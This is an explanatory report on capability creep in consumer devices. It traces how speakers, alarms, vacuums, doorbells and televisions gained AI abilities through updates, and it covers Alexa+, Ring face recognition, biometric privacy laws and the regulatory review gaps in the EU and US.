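# Capability creep in consumer products: how devices gain AI abilities without new review

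## What capability creep is and what review a consumer product gets

Capability creep occurs when small additions to what a product can sense, infer, connect to and do add up to far more than the maker first sold. Suppose a family buys a speaker in 2021 to play music from a phone. It uses its microphones only to adjust the sound to the shape of the room. A year later, an over-the-air update (new software that the maker sends over the internet after sale) lets the speaker use the same microphones for voice commands. The next update adds recognition of breaking glass and smoke alarms, and another links the speaker to the lights and the front-door lock. In 2026 the maker replaces the voice assistant with a language-model agent, which is a language model that can take actions by calling tools as well as answer questions. The speaker has the same name and hardware as in 2021, but it can now order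 groceries and unlock the door for the person who delivers them.

Televisions, doorbells, toys and routers can also gain abilities through updates. Much of this is welcome, because updates fix security holes and people like their devices to improve. The problem is the combined effect of the updates. If the maker had launched the 2026 speaker as a new kind of product, a home agent with microphones and the ability to unlock the door, buyers, journalists and perhaps regulators would have examined it as a whole. Because it was launched as a music speaker and changed through four updates, nobody had a particular reason to do that at any point.

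The Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services' *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (2024), a desk study for the UK's product safety regulator, found limited evidence of concrete harm from AI in consumer products and judged many of the risks theoretical. The research ended in September 2024, so the finding is weak evidence about the household agents that came later.

### Capability creep and function creep

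Function creep is an older term for the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original one. Capability creep concerns what the device itself can do. If detectives obtain the speaker's recordings, or an insurer buys its record of smoke alarms, that is function creep, because the device can do nothing new. If an update enables the speaker to tell a child's voice from an adult's, that is capability creep, even if nobody ever looks at the result. Each tends to lead to the other, since people find uses for new abilities and a profitable use is a reason to build more of them.

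The literature has mostly not distinguished between the two, and for a long time it lacked a definition. Koops (2021) observed in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise developments in technology, but that no one had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...".

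In Koops's definition, a system's proper activity is the job it is there to do. A change is imperceptibly transformative when each step looks like more of the same but the steps together make the system a different kind of thing. This makes the change contestable, because nobody acknowledged the transformation and the debate that should have come with it has not happened. For Koops, the missing acknowledgement also separates function creep from innovation so, on his view, a maker who announces a new ability and argues for it in public is not engaging in function creep, even if adding the ability is a mistake. As worded, the definition covers new abilities as well as new uses, which is one reason to have a separate name for the former.

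In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that such change is the "modus operandi" of any algorithmic system. Engineers build these systems so that people can repurpose them. A system that controls entry to company grounds, for example, can later record attendance or check that workers wear face masks. In Kornweitz's view, calling this "creep" wrongly presents it as a lapse in something the designers otherwise control.

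In the essay's main case, the software did not change. The UN World Food Programme keeps a database with biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government because they might now appear to be supplying data to the United States. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The workers' fear came from a use that was only possible, so a definition based on changes in what the system does would not cover this case.

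The objection seems about half right. Change is normal for connected products, and makers design for it. The Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services lists "mutability" among the core characteristics of AI, along with autonomy, opacity and the need for data. But calling a change "contestable" means only that it calls for an argument, and a routine change can do that too. Kornweitz makes a stronger point in asking who sets the baseline. For a household product, the baseline is the earlier version against which somebody measures a change. Whoever picks that version and describes what the product is for largely decides what counts as creep. A maker that calls its speaker a "home platform" from the first day can add almost anything without exceeding the description.

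As early as 2013, Wisman argued in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design* that the European Union's policy on the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet) was laying the ground for surveillance. Wisman preferred the term "purpose creep" for reusing data for a goal other than the one it was collected for, because "function creep" originally described inventions that ended up serving a different function.

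The paper's most useful example is the smart electricity meter, which shows both kinds of creep. The meter reports consumption at regular intervals, and from those figures an observer can work out when a household's day begins and ends, and perhaps its religion. Those inferences depend on what someone does with the data. The meter also lets the operator cut off the supply without entering the home, which no one could do with an older meter, whatever their purpose. Utilities were already installing this remote switch, but much else in the paper is conjecture, such as the idea that police might one day stop cars remotely through the emergency-call system. Wisman offers the larger claim about European policy as a hypothesis.

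### The capability profile

A meter that gains a remote switch has changed in a different respect from a speaker that starts to recognise breaking glass, and the word "smart" covers both. A capability profile separates them. It is a list of what a product can sense, infer, connect to and act on, and who can change it. For the hypothetical speaker it might look like this:

| Part of the profile | The speaker in 2021 | The speaker in 2026 |
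|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Microphones, for tuning the sound | The same microphones, now open to speech and household noises |
| Inference | The acoustics of the room | What people want; whether glass has broken or an alarm has gone off |
| Connection | A phone and the home network | Also the lights, the door lock, online shops and the language model's servers |
| Action | Plays music | Also places orders and unlocks the door |
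| Control over updates | The maker | The maker, and in part the supplier of the language model |

Nearly all of the change is in the rows below sensing, so anyone who judged the speaker by its hardware would conclude that little had happened. The rows also affect one another. Mishearing a request is a nuisance when the speaker can only play the wrong song, but it matters much more once the speaker can open a door.

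Unlike the other four entries on the list, control over updates is a fact about the maker and its suppliers. It is included because it determines how long the other four will stay true. Buyers seldom have much information about it. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed 184 smart devices, including phones, hearing aids and door locks. About 89% of the manufacturers' web pages did not disclose how long the products would receive updates, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Staff Paper Finds Most Smart Products Manufacturers Fail to Disclose*. The staff then tried basic Google searches, which failed to find the information for over 67% of the devices, as they reported in the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting*. In some cases the information was on the maker's own site, often in the help pages.

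The FTC staff were worried about devices no longer receiving updates, since they may become insecure or stop working. This constrains any remedy for capability creep, because the same channel delivers both repairs and new abilities. Whether owners get a say in the new abilities is a separate question. Raicu, in *From "Surprise and Delight" to "Startle and Dismay"*, recalls that companies that added features to existing devices without offering a choice often spoke of wanting to "surprise and delight" their customers.

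### Who checks a product, and when

Products are subject to three kinds of check, in combinations that vary by product. In pre-market review, an authority or independent body must examine a product before it goes on sale. Under self-declaration, the manufacturer assesses the product and declares that it meets the rules. Post-market surveillance consists of checks, incident reports and recalls once the product is on sale.

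An ordinary wireless speaker gets at most a self-declaration by its maker, followed by post-market surveillance. In Europe, it counts as radio equipment. The European Union's *Directive 2014/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets the maker carry out an internal procedure and declare "on his sole responsibility" that the equipment meets the essential requirements. The directive's chapter on *Conformity of radio equipment* also offers procedures that involve an outside body, but for the basic requirements the maker chooses which to use.

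The main authority in the United States is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which "does not provide pre-market approvals of products", according to its *Online Sellers Safety Guide FAQs*. The CPSC's *Retailers Product Safety and Your Responsibilities* explains that only certain products for adults fall under a binding federal safety rule. For the many others, the system relies heavily on voluntary standards that industry mostly writes itself. In one partial exception, a wireless speaker needs an authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission before sale, but that examination covers its radio emissions, not what it infers or does.

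The American maker or importer of a toy, or of any other product primarily for children 12 or younger, must issue a certificate that is generally based on tests by an outside laboratory. The company must repeat most of those tests every 12 months and retest after any material change. Medical devices that carry more than a low risk usually go through pre-market review, as do some later changes to their software. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. In the United States, Congress left motor vehicles out of its definition of a consumer product, and carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards.

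Most consumer electronics never had a pre-market review, so it can be misleading to say that a speaker or television has "escaped review." Usually, the maker assessed the speaker once, as a speaker, then added abilities, and nobody reassessed the product with them.

The European Union is now tying the strictness of its checks more closely to what a product does. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for nearly all products with digital elements. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. By default, manufacturers still declare their own products compliant. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide from the law firm CMS, puts the vast majority of products in this default category, including smart televisions without dedicated security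 functions.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes which products belong on the list of "important" products, the tier above the default. Smart speakers with a built-in virtual assistant are in class I, the lower of the list's two classes, and so are internet-connected toys that can speak or film. The maker of a class I product may still declare conformity on its own, but only if it fully applies recognised standards or an equivalent scheme. If it does not, or if no such standards exist, an outside body must assess the product. An outside body always takes part in assessing class II products, which include firewalls.

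The 2021 version of the hypothetical speaker would presumably fall in the default tier and the 2026 version in class I. A device that changes from one to the other through updates enters class I after it has been assessed. Whether the maker must assess it again depends on whether the update is a "substantial modification", which in EU product law means a change large enough that the product counts as newly placed on the market.

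Some products may never move into a stricter review tier, however many abilities they gain. The tier depends on a product's core functionality, and extra abilities do not by themselves change the tier. The European Commission gives the example of a smartphone with an integrated password manager, which is generally not classed as a password manager. By the same reasoning, a television that acquires a voice assistant could well remain a television and keep the lighter procedure, though the Commission does not address that case. The maker must still consider the security of the whole product, including integrated components, and under the Cyber Resilience Act it must keep the technical documentation up to date for at least the support period. A diligent maker would therefore notice the added abilities, but in the default tier no outsider has to check whether it did.

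Review of abilities added after the sale depends mostly on post-market surveillance. Each EU member state must designate an authority to carry it out, and under the Act these authorities can require measures even against a product that complies with the rules, if it still poses a significant cybersecurity risk. American powers are weaker in one respect. Companies must report products that may create a substantial risk of injury, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains that the CPSC can generally order a recall only after an administrative hearing, so in most cases it first tries to negotiate a voluntary one.

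Former staff fear that the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. But the agency's leadership announced the return of a quorum and spoke of "unprecedented enforcement results" in the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

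The CPSC describes itself as small and dependent on reports from the public. Such reports work tolerably well for a heater that catches fire, because the owner notices. But an owner may not notice when a speaker starts inferring new information from household sounds, so even a well-staffed agency would find it hard to police capability creep this way.

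## How a product gains abilities after it is sold

A maker can add an ability to a product after sale by sending new software to the device, switching on hardware already inside it, replacing the software on its own servers, linking the device to other products and accounts, or changing the settings and terms. Many products change in several of these ways. Each leaves different traces for the owner and for an outsider who wants to check, so how easily anyone notices a new ability depends a good deal on how the maker adds it.

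### New software on the device

An over-the-air update replaces some or all of the software stored on the device. The owner may see a notice and a restart, or nothing if the device installs the update overnight.

Samsung's Family Hub refrigerators have a touchscreen in the door. The 2025 models sold for between $1,899 and $3,499 with no adverts on the screen, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Breaking Free* (2026), a report on how digital products get worse. Software updates then added adverts that appear when the fridge is idle. This is closer to function creep than capability creep, because the screen could always have shown adverts. But software updates can also add more significant abilities, such as face recognition for a doorbell camera.

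Outsiders can read the version number and any release notes. Finding out what else changed is much harder, because makers often protect the software and researchers struggle to extract it. In *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices*, Prakash, Xie and Huang (2022) partly avoided this problem by using network traffic that volunteers had recorded in 4,562 homes between April 2019 and October 2021. When a device contacts a web server without encryption, it often sends a short label with the name and version of the software making the request. The researchers collected these labels for four common components, including cURL, a program for transferring data over the internet, and compared each version with the newest one available on the same date.

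None of the smart-home devices ran the latest version of any of the four components. Half of all the devices that used cURL, including ordinary computers, had a copy at least 14 releases behind, or about 14 months old. A copy that old had a median of 11 known vulnerabilities that the latest version would have avoided. Some devices received updates during the study, but these often contained an old version of the component. Samsung's SmartThings devices used the same version of cURL for more than 20 months.

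These findings are now old, and only 359 of the 23,837 devices looked like smart-home products, more than a hundred of them SmartThings devices. Prakash and colleagues also could not tell whether makers were slow to send updates or owners were slow to install them. The study is reasonable evidence that a device can receive updates and still have old security holes. It is little help in tracking capability creep, because a speaker's version of cURL does not show whether the speaker has started to recognise voices.

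### Hardware that was already inside

A software update cannot add a microphone to a device, so a manufacturer has a reason to install one at the factory if it might be useful later. Google installed one in Nest Secure, a home alarm system. In early February 2019, it announced that owners could now use a switch in the app to turn the system into "an always-listening Assistant speaker". According to the Daily Herald's *Google forgot to notify customers it put microphones in Nest security systems*, Nest Secure had been on sale for 18 months, and customers had not known until then that it contained a microphone.

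Google said that it had never meant to keep the microphone secret and that leaving it out of the technical specifications was an error. According to The Washington Post, the company also said in its February announcement that the microphone was "not enabled by default". The designers apparently thought the alarm might one day listen for breaking glass. Trusted Reviews found Google's explanation believable, because a company trying to smuggle recording devices into homes would be unlikely to announce them in a press release. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit group, asked the FTC to seek the sale of Nest and to make Google give up any data it had wrongfully obtained from Nest customers, according to Fortune (2019).

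Google's account is plausible, but the case is troubling even if the account is true. Buyers who read the specifications would have concluded that the alarm had no microphone. While the microphone was off, it would have produced no network traffic for a researcher to find, so an outsider would have needed to open the device to discover it. HotHardware's *Google Put A Microphone In Nest Secure And Didn't Bother Telling Anyone* noted that Google later added the microphone to the product page. Google was right to do so, but anyone who wants to know what it originally told buyers now needs an old copy of the page.

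### A new model behind an unchanged device

A smart speaker's voice assistant runs mostly on the maker's servers. The speaker records a request and sends it to the servers, which work out what it means and what to do. If the maker replaces the software on the servers, every connected speaker can do new things, including ones bought years ago.

The largest example so far is Amazon's move from Alexa to Alexa+. The new assistant runs on "an entirely new architecture" of language models from Amazon and Anthropic, according to Amazon (2026), and it can order takeaway, book a ride or schedule a home repair. It does not need a new device. The Consumer Reports reviewer mostly used it on a first-generation Echo Show 15, a smart display Amazon designed for the old Alexa.

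In January 2026 Amazon began automatically switching some American Prime members to Alexa+, its new assistant. Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, reported that Amazon did not ask first and that users complained about this on Reddit. According to Android Authority, Amazon did send a message that presented the upgrade as a free perk and explained how to reverse it with a voice command. Owners in most other countries have had more say. According to Amazon's guide to the international launch (2026), when Alexa+ reached Japan in October 2026, people with a compatible device could register and wait for an invitation. By then the assistant had arrived in 13 countries.

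Canceling Alexa+ does not quite restore the old speaker. According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, the device returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode turned on. In this mode, the speaker keeps listening briefly after it answers so that the owner can make another request without repeating the wake word. Owners who had never used the mode therefore have a speaker that listens a little longer than before, unless they turn it off.

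Amazon continued the changeover after the switch, making Alexa+ free for all Fire TV users in the United States in August 2026. *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features* (Rao, 2026) describes further upgrades, including improved reasoning, due to start in November and continue into the next year.

Amazon publicized all this, so nobody needed special equipment to detect it. If a company quietly replaced one model with another, the change would be much harder to spot, because the hardware, the name and perhaps even the software on the device would stay the same, and encrypted traffic would still go to the same company. An outsider would have to compare the assistant's results on the same tasks before and after the change, which is possible only if they thought to run the tasks beforehand.

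### Links to other accounts and devices

Roomba robot vacuums have collected mapping data since 2015, and in March 2017 their maker, iRobot, linked them to Alexa. That July, its chief executive, Colin Angle, told Reuters that many smart-home services would become possible "once you have a rich map of the home". Fortune (2017) reported that iRobot might sell its maps to Amazon, Apple or Alphabet within a couple of years.

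The widespread claim that iRobot would sell customers' maps was wrong. Reuters amended its article after iRobot said it would give the data to some companies for free, as MIT Technology Review noted in an update to its report. CE Pro also issued a correction, adding that iRobot would share maps only with the customer's consent. IEEE Spectrum (2017) wrote that the company probably did not deserve the controversy.

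iRobot did go on to link its maps to another company's assistant. In October 2018 it announced a collaboration with Google around the Roomba i7+, then its latest model. The vacuum drew a floor plan with a low-resolution camera and a motion sensor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google teams up with iRobot to give smart home devices spatial awareness* (2018). It also remembered the names of rooms, so an owner could tell Google's assistant to have it clean the kitchen. The companies said they would look for more ways to combine their products and that customers could choose whether to opt in, according to the announcement as AZ Big Media published it.

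The link made the vacuum's cleaning map potentially useful to lights, thermostats and any other device that works better with information about where the rooms are, without changing what the vacuum could sense. Owners are more likely to notice this kind of change than most others, because they usually have to connect two accounts themselves. But they may not notice a later change in what data the accounts share. A researcher monitoring the home network might miss it too, since the two companies can exchange the data directly between their servers.

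Each new link to an outside service matters more when an assistant can act on requests. An update in July 2026 gave Alexa+ more connections to outside services and more payment options (Wilmot, 2026, *Alexa+ just got a major free update*). In October, a collaboration with the travel company eDreams ODIGEO let Echo speakers book holidays (Wilmot, 2026, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*).

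### Changed settings and terms

Sometimes the maker only withdraws a choice. Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could have the device process their voice commands itself, so that Amazon never received the recordings. In an email to owners, Amazon said it was ending this option to "expand Alexa's capabilities with generative AI features" that depend on its cloud servers, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. If owners did nothing, Amazon changed their setting to "Don't save recordings". Under that setting, Amazon receives the audio and deletes it after handling the request, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

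Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the local option, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. The figure suggests that few people lost something they valued, but most of Amazon's customers could not have chosen the option, because it existed on only three Echo models and only for users in the United States who had set the device to English. The Conversation (2025) pointed out that owners who do not let Amazon save their recordings now lose the personalisation features, which makes this remaining choice less attractive than before.

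The email apparently went only to people who had the setting switched on, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. That was a sensible way to notify those affected, but the wider public learned of the change because a recipient posted the email on Reddit. In principle, an outsider could have confirmed the change by comparing how much data an Echo sent before and after the deadline.

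The Echo Show 15 was one of the three models. Since early 2025 it has lost the option to process speech locally and gained an assistant built on language models and links to a growing list of services. According to Amazon's explanation, the decision about voice recordings helped prepare for the larger changes that came later, though it looked minor at the time.

### Why makers keep adding abilities

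Amazon has a reason to seek more revenue from devices it has already sold. Alexa lost the company $25 billion over several years, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Popular Science. Amazon earns money once from selling a speaker but pays to run the servers behind it for as long as people talk to it. Alexa+, which costs $19.99 a month in the United States or comes with a Prime membership, gives people a reason to pay regularly.

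Adding abilities to products already sold can also increase a company's sales. In May 2026 Amazon brought a new shopping assistant to its app, website and Echo devices. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes how a customer can discuss a child's science project with the speaker and later ask the app for the supplies without explaining the project again. This is convenient for the customer and profitable for Amazon, and it requires the company to remember what people said to the speaker at home.

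Data about the home can attract partners and investors as well as customers. In 2017 investors welcomed Angle's plans, and iRobot's share price rose to $102. Amazon, Apple and Alphabet were all promoting their voice assistants as the way to control a home, so a maker of vacuums or lamps that refused to connect to any of them risked losing buyers to competitors that did.

Shared components make it easier to add abilities to a product. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same free software in products as different as Google Nest devices, Vizio televisions and Roomba vacuums. Language models are becoming a shared component too, since a maker can rent one from a supplier instead of developing its own. A maker needs much less reason to add an ability when it takes a few weeks of work instead of a few years.

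### What makers learn from connected products

Makers can also use the connection that delivers updates to collect data on how people use the product. *Dataveillance, Design, and the Demise of Interpretive Flexibility* (Aho, 2025) argues that this shifts power from users to designers. Sociologists of technology have long argued that people partly decide what a product is for after they buy it, often in ways its designers never expected. Aho thinks this is less and less true. Designers can watch how people use a connected product, decide which uses they want and send an update that discourages the rest, so in effect they can keep testing the product for as long as they like.

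Aho's clearest evidence comes from a series of Nintendo fighting games. Players of the 2001 game discovered glitches that allowed advanced techniques, and since Nintendo could not update the game, those techniques became part of it. People were still finding new strategies two decades later. For the 2014 game, Nintendo collected data on how people played and released 14 updates in under three years. Aho accepts that this made the game fairer and more enjoyable for most players, but the designers often removed powerful tricks that players discovered.

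Aho writes about video games and names smart fridges, televisions and robot vacuums as products where designers have similar power, but does not study any of them. The argument is also mainly about updates that narrow what people can do with a product, while capability creep widens what the product can do. It is still relevant to capability creep because a maker with continuous data on use can see which additions people accept and which they switch off, while owners and regulators see only the finished update.

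### Updates that help and updates that take away

Makers have a good case for keeping this power. Updates deliver security fixes and can keep an old product useful, as Alexa+ did for the reviewer's Echo Show. The reviewer called the new assistant "a big step forward", especially for controlling a smart home, despite some strange glitches. Amazon says tens of millions of people joined its early-access programme and customers use Alexa+ more than twice as much as the old assistant. These are the company's own figures, and people who sign up early are likely to be enthusiasts, but the figures still count against the idea that makers are forcing unwanted abilities on everyone.

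The makers' argument is much stronger for repairs than for new features. A maker can usually make a new feature optional, as Amazon did when it let owners in Japan ask for Alexa+.

The Norwegian Consumer Council accepts that updates can keep software secure and improve products, but it objects that makers use the same access to extract more money from people who have already paid. After Futurehome, a smart-home company, went bankrupt, its new owners introduced an annual subscription of about 100 euros for functions that had been free. Without it, hubs, thermostats and lighting controls lost key features. People who had built these devices into their homes could not easily switch to another brand, and some compared the change to extortion.

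The Council is a consumer advocate and chose its examples to make a point. It does not estimate what share of updates leave people worse off, so we can't tell from its report whether Futurehome is typical. But the report does identify a real imbalance, because makers often use technical locks to stop anyone else from altering a product, which leaves owners unable to remove additions they dislike or restore functions they miss.

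Buyers might at least want to know how long the maker will keep changing the product. Only 21 of the product pages in the FTC staff survey addressed this, and some of those used unhelpful phrases such as "lifetime technical support". Two pages promised lifetime support, but another part of the maker's website contradicted them. One of those devices had stopped receiving security updates in 2021.

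The staff spent at most three minutes on each page and did not open linked manuals or warranties, so some makers may have disclosed more than the figure suggests. Still, few buyers would search for longer. The staff suggested that failing to say how long support lasts could break American law on warranties or deceptive practices, depending on the facts. They looked only for the length of support and did not check whether any page told buyers what later updates might add.

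## New uses for sensors already in the home

A camera captures far more than its first software uses. A new doorbell camera might only check whether each frame of video differs from the one before, which is enough to tell the owner that something moved. The same frames also show whether it was a person and, if so, the person's clothes and face. The maker can extract those details by running a model trained to find them on its own servers. This expands the inference entry in the camera's capability profile without changing the sensing entry.

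Hardware sets a limit, since software cannot recover detail that the sensor never captured. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, asked whether old Ring cameras would get face recognition. Amazon, which owns Ring, answered that the feature would be available on Ring's 2K and 4K devices. But people want a sharp picture anyway, so a maker can sell hardware that supports a later AI feature without having planned that feature. New software can also use details that earlier versions did not. Hall (2026) reported in June, in *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*, that Google's cameras would start to recognise people by their clothes.

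### Ring doorbells, from motion alerts to face recognition

Ring's early battery-powered doorbells detected moving heat sources, sent an alert to the owner's phone and let the owner see and talk to whoever was outside. Later software could distinguish people from passing cars and swaying branches. This was already a new use of the same camera, and a welcome one because it reduced false alerts.

In 2018 Ring launched Neighbors, an app where people post clips and warnings for others who live nearby. The doorbells gained no new sensing or inference abilities, but the app made it easy for their recordings to reach neighbours and the police. Ring had partnerships with over 400 police departments by 2019, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). In November 2025, Ring (2025) reported that 2,723 police departments and 626 fire departments were on its service for public agencies. It also said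 it had no mechanism for giving police live video.

Search Party followed in autumn 2025. Someone who has lost a dog posts a picture of it in the Ring app, and software looks for a similar dog in recordings from nearby outdoor Ring cameras. If it finds one, it alerts the camera's owner, who chooses whether to share the clip. The feature is on by default for eligible cameras with a subscription. The search works much better if most cameras on the street take part, and few owners would turn it on themselves.

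Before Search Party, a neighbour who wanted to help had to look through their own video. Now software can search many households' video for one target, which no single doorbell can do.

Amazon advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026, and many viewers found it alarming. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts who had been writing to Amazon about Ring since 2019, took up their complaint. Markey (2026) told Amazon's chief executive in a letter that the technology "can just as easily search for and identify individual humans". He was partly right, because the method of searching many cameras at once would also work for people, but a model that recognises dogs cannot recognise a particular person. Ring would need a face-recognition model for that, and it had started offering one two months earlier.

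Ring denies having joined the two. EFF asked whether the company would be technically able, if police compelled it, to list every camera that had detected a certain person's face, and Amazon answered only "No." That answer describes the system as it stood in 2025, and Amazon can change the software. In an email to staff that the news site 404 Media obtained in February 2026, Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, wrote that the company had created Search Party "first for finding dogs". He also imagined a future with almost no neighbourhood crime. The email makes the viewers' worry hard to dismiss, though it is far from a plan to search for people.

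### How a doorbell recognises a face

Ring began rolling out its face-recognition feature, Familiar Faces, in the United States and Canada in December 2025. It is off by default. Owners who turn it on can name up to 50 people, and the doorbell's alerts then change from "person detected" to "Emma at Front Door".

Ring has not explained its model in detail, but most modern face recognition systems work in roughly the same way. The software finds a face in the video frame, then turns and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network converts the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. Developers train the network on many photographs so that pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

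To recognise a visitor, the system compares the new template, x, with each stored template, y. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The score is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If the highest score is above a threshold, the system reports that person's name. With a high threshold, the doorbell will sometimes fail to recognise that person, and with a low one it will sometimes mistake a stranger for them.

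Mistakes also become more likely as the owner saves more faces. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f, the chance that a stranger falsely matches at least one of N saved faces is about 1 − (1 − f)^N. Suppose, for illustration, that f is 1 in 10,000 and the owner has saved 50 faces. Each stranger has about a 0.5% chance of getting somebody else's name, so 200 different strangers passing the door in a month would produce about one wrong name. Ring says it tests its models across gender, ethnicity and age, but it does not publish detailed results, so outsiders cannot repeat this calculation with real figures.

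The software has to make a template of a passer-by's face and compare it with the saved faces to check for a match. It therefore has to scan everyone who comes close enough, including people the owner has no interest in. Deleting their templates quickly would limit how they could be used later, but their faces would still be scanned.

### Markey's objection and Amazon's replies

Markey asked Amazon in October 2025 how Ring would obtain informed consent from passers-by, delivery workers and guests. Ring replied that customers agree to use its products lawfully and that its app reminds them that the law may require consent. When he asked how people approaching a house would learn that a camera might collect their biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify someone), Ring referred him to the same answer. Ring itself therefore does not notify passers-by or ask for their consent.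 Markey concluded that the public had "no right to consent to a facial scan".

Owners can ask a sister or a babysitter for permission, but they cannot realistically ask a courier they have never met. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) makes the same point about the stranger who cuts across the drive. Ring's reminder may help shift legal responsibility to owners, but it gives them a task that is often impossible.

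Deletion has a similar problem. Ring told Markey that people who appear in someone else's recording should contact the device's owner. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, so a driver who wanted their data deleted might have to ask hundreds of households, without knowing which had turned the feature on.

Amazon has given different accounts of when it deletes unnamed faces. It told EFF that the system removes them if the person does not return within the owner's video storage period, which can be 30 to 180 days. In a later letter to Markey, it gave a flat 30 days. According to SmarterArticles, Ring's help page gives the period as 30 days without a recognition. If the help page is accurate, the system could keep an unnamed template for years if it belongs to a postal worker who comes every weekday, because each visit would restart the 30 days. The system keeps named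 faces until the owner deletes them.

Amazon has reasonable arguments for Ring's face recognition. Owners must turn it on, it can spare them an alert every time a child comes home, and Ring says it does not use the face data to train models. Face recognition was also common in security cameras before Ring offered it. A doorbell without it still records the courier, and a neighbour with a good memory can recognise people too. But software can attach a name to every visit with little effort and without relying on anyone's memory. Amazon also keeps the face templates in its cloud and does the matching there. The reassurance that face data stays on the device, which SmarterArticles found in press summaries of the companies' position, is therefore wrong for Ring.

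### Where biometric laws kept the feature out

Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Quebec, or Portland, Oregon. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. If a court found that Ring had negligently scanned a million people in Illinois, the damages could reach $1 billion.

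Texas also requires notice and consent, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only its attorney general can sue. Portland bars private businesses from using face recognition in places of public accommodation, such as shops and hotels. A private front door may not count as one, so Amazon may be avoiding a lawsuit there that it could win.

EFF argued in *Ring's Face Scan Plan* that Amazon's decision to stay out of Illinois and Texas strongly suggests the feature would not survive legal scrutiny there. That seems plausible for Illinois, although a company facing damages on this scale might hold back the feature even if it thought it would probably win. EFF added that many other states require consent. When EFF asked about those states, Amazon again said that it expects customers to follow the law.

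Ring still listed those four places as exclusions in late 2026, and elsewhere the dispute had moved to court. In June Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring for at least $5 million on behalf of people whose faces the cameras had scanned, according to Engadget's *Amazon, Ring sued for alleged privacy violations from facial recognition tools*. The suit relies on general laws, including Virginia's consumer protection and computer crimes acts, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. In September a California judge combined similar suits against Google over its Nest cameras. Face detection is not available on Nest cameras in Illinois, according to Google's help page.

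Amazon asked the court to dismiss Sigwalt's case. Two of its arguments were that the plaintiffs had not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they could not use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers had not authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

Amazon's second argument is serious because courts are usually wary of reading an old general law as if it were a new specific one. Almost any passer-by would find the first argument hard to answer. The people suing Google admit that they cannot say with certainty which devices scanned them or when, which they blame on the way Google built the system. If courts require plaintiffs to prove this at the start, the people with the strongest reason to complain will rarely reach the evidence stage. By early November no court had found either company liable.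 Apple had meanwhile announced cameras and a doorbell that can recognise familiar faces.

### Televisions that identify what is on the screen

A television processes every picture it shows, so it needs no extra sensor to identify what people are watching. Automatic content recognition (ACR) samples the picture or sound and turns each sample into a fingerprint, a short code that stays much the same for the same scene. The television sends the fingerprints to a server, which compares them with a library of known programmes, films and adverts. The company that runs the service can use the matches to recommend programmes, measure audiences and target advertising.

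Samsung began building automatic content recognition into its televisions in 2012, followed by LG in 2013 and Vizio and Roku in 2014, according to *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo et al., 2024). The FTC sued Vizio in 2017, alleging that it had collected second-by-second viewing data from 11 million televisions and sold it, under a setting vaguely named "Smart Interactivity". Vizio had also installed the software remotely on sets that people already owned, which makes this an unusually clear case of capability creep. The company paid $2.2 million, or about 20 cents per television, to settle with the FTC and New Jersey, and agreed to ask for express consent.

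Anselmi and colleagues measured automatic content recognition (ACR) traffic from Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States. They ran hour-long sessions with an antenna, streaming apps, a laptop and a games console, first with tracking allowed and then after opting out. The data was encrypted, so they recorded when the televisions contacted servers with "acr" in their names and how much they sent. According to LG's documentation, its software takes a sample every 10 milliseconds, and the television sent data about every 15 seconds. Traffic was heaviest for broadcasts and devices connected by HDMI, so a television used only as a laptop screen still sent data. The traffic stopped after the researchers opted out.

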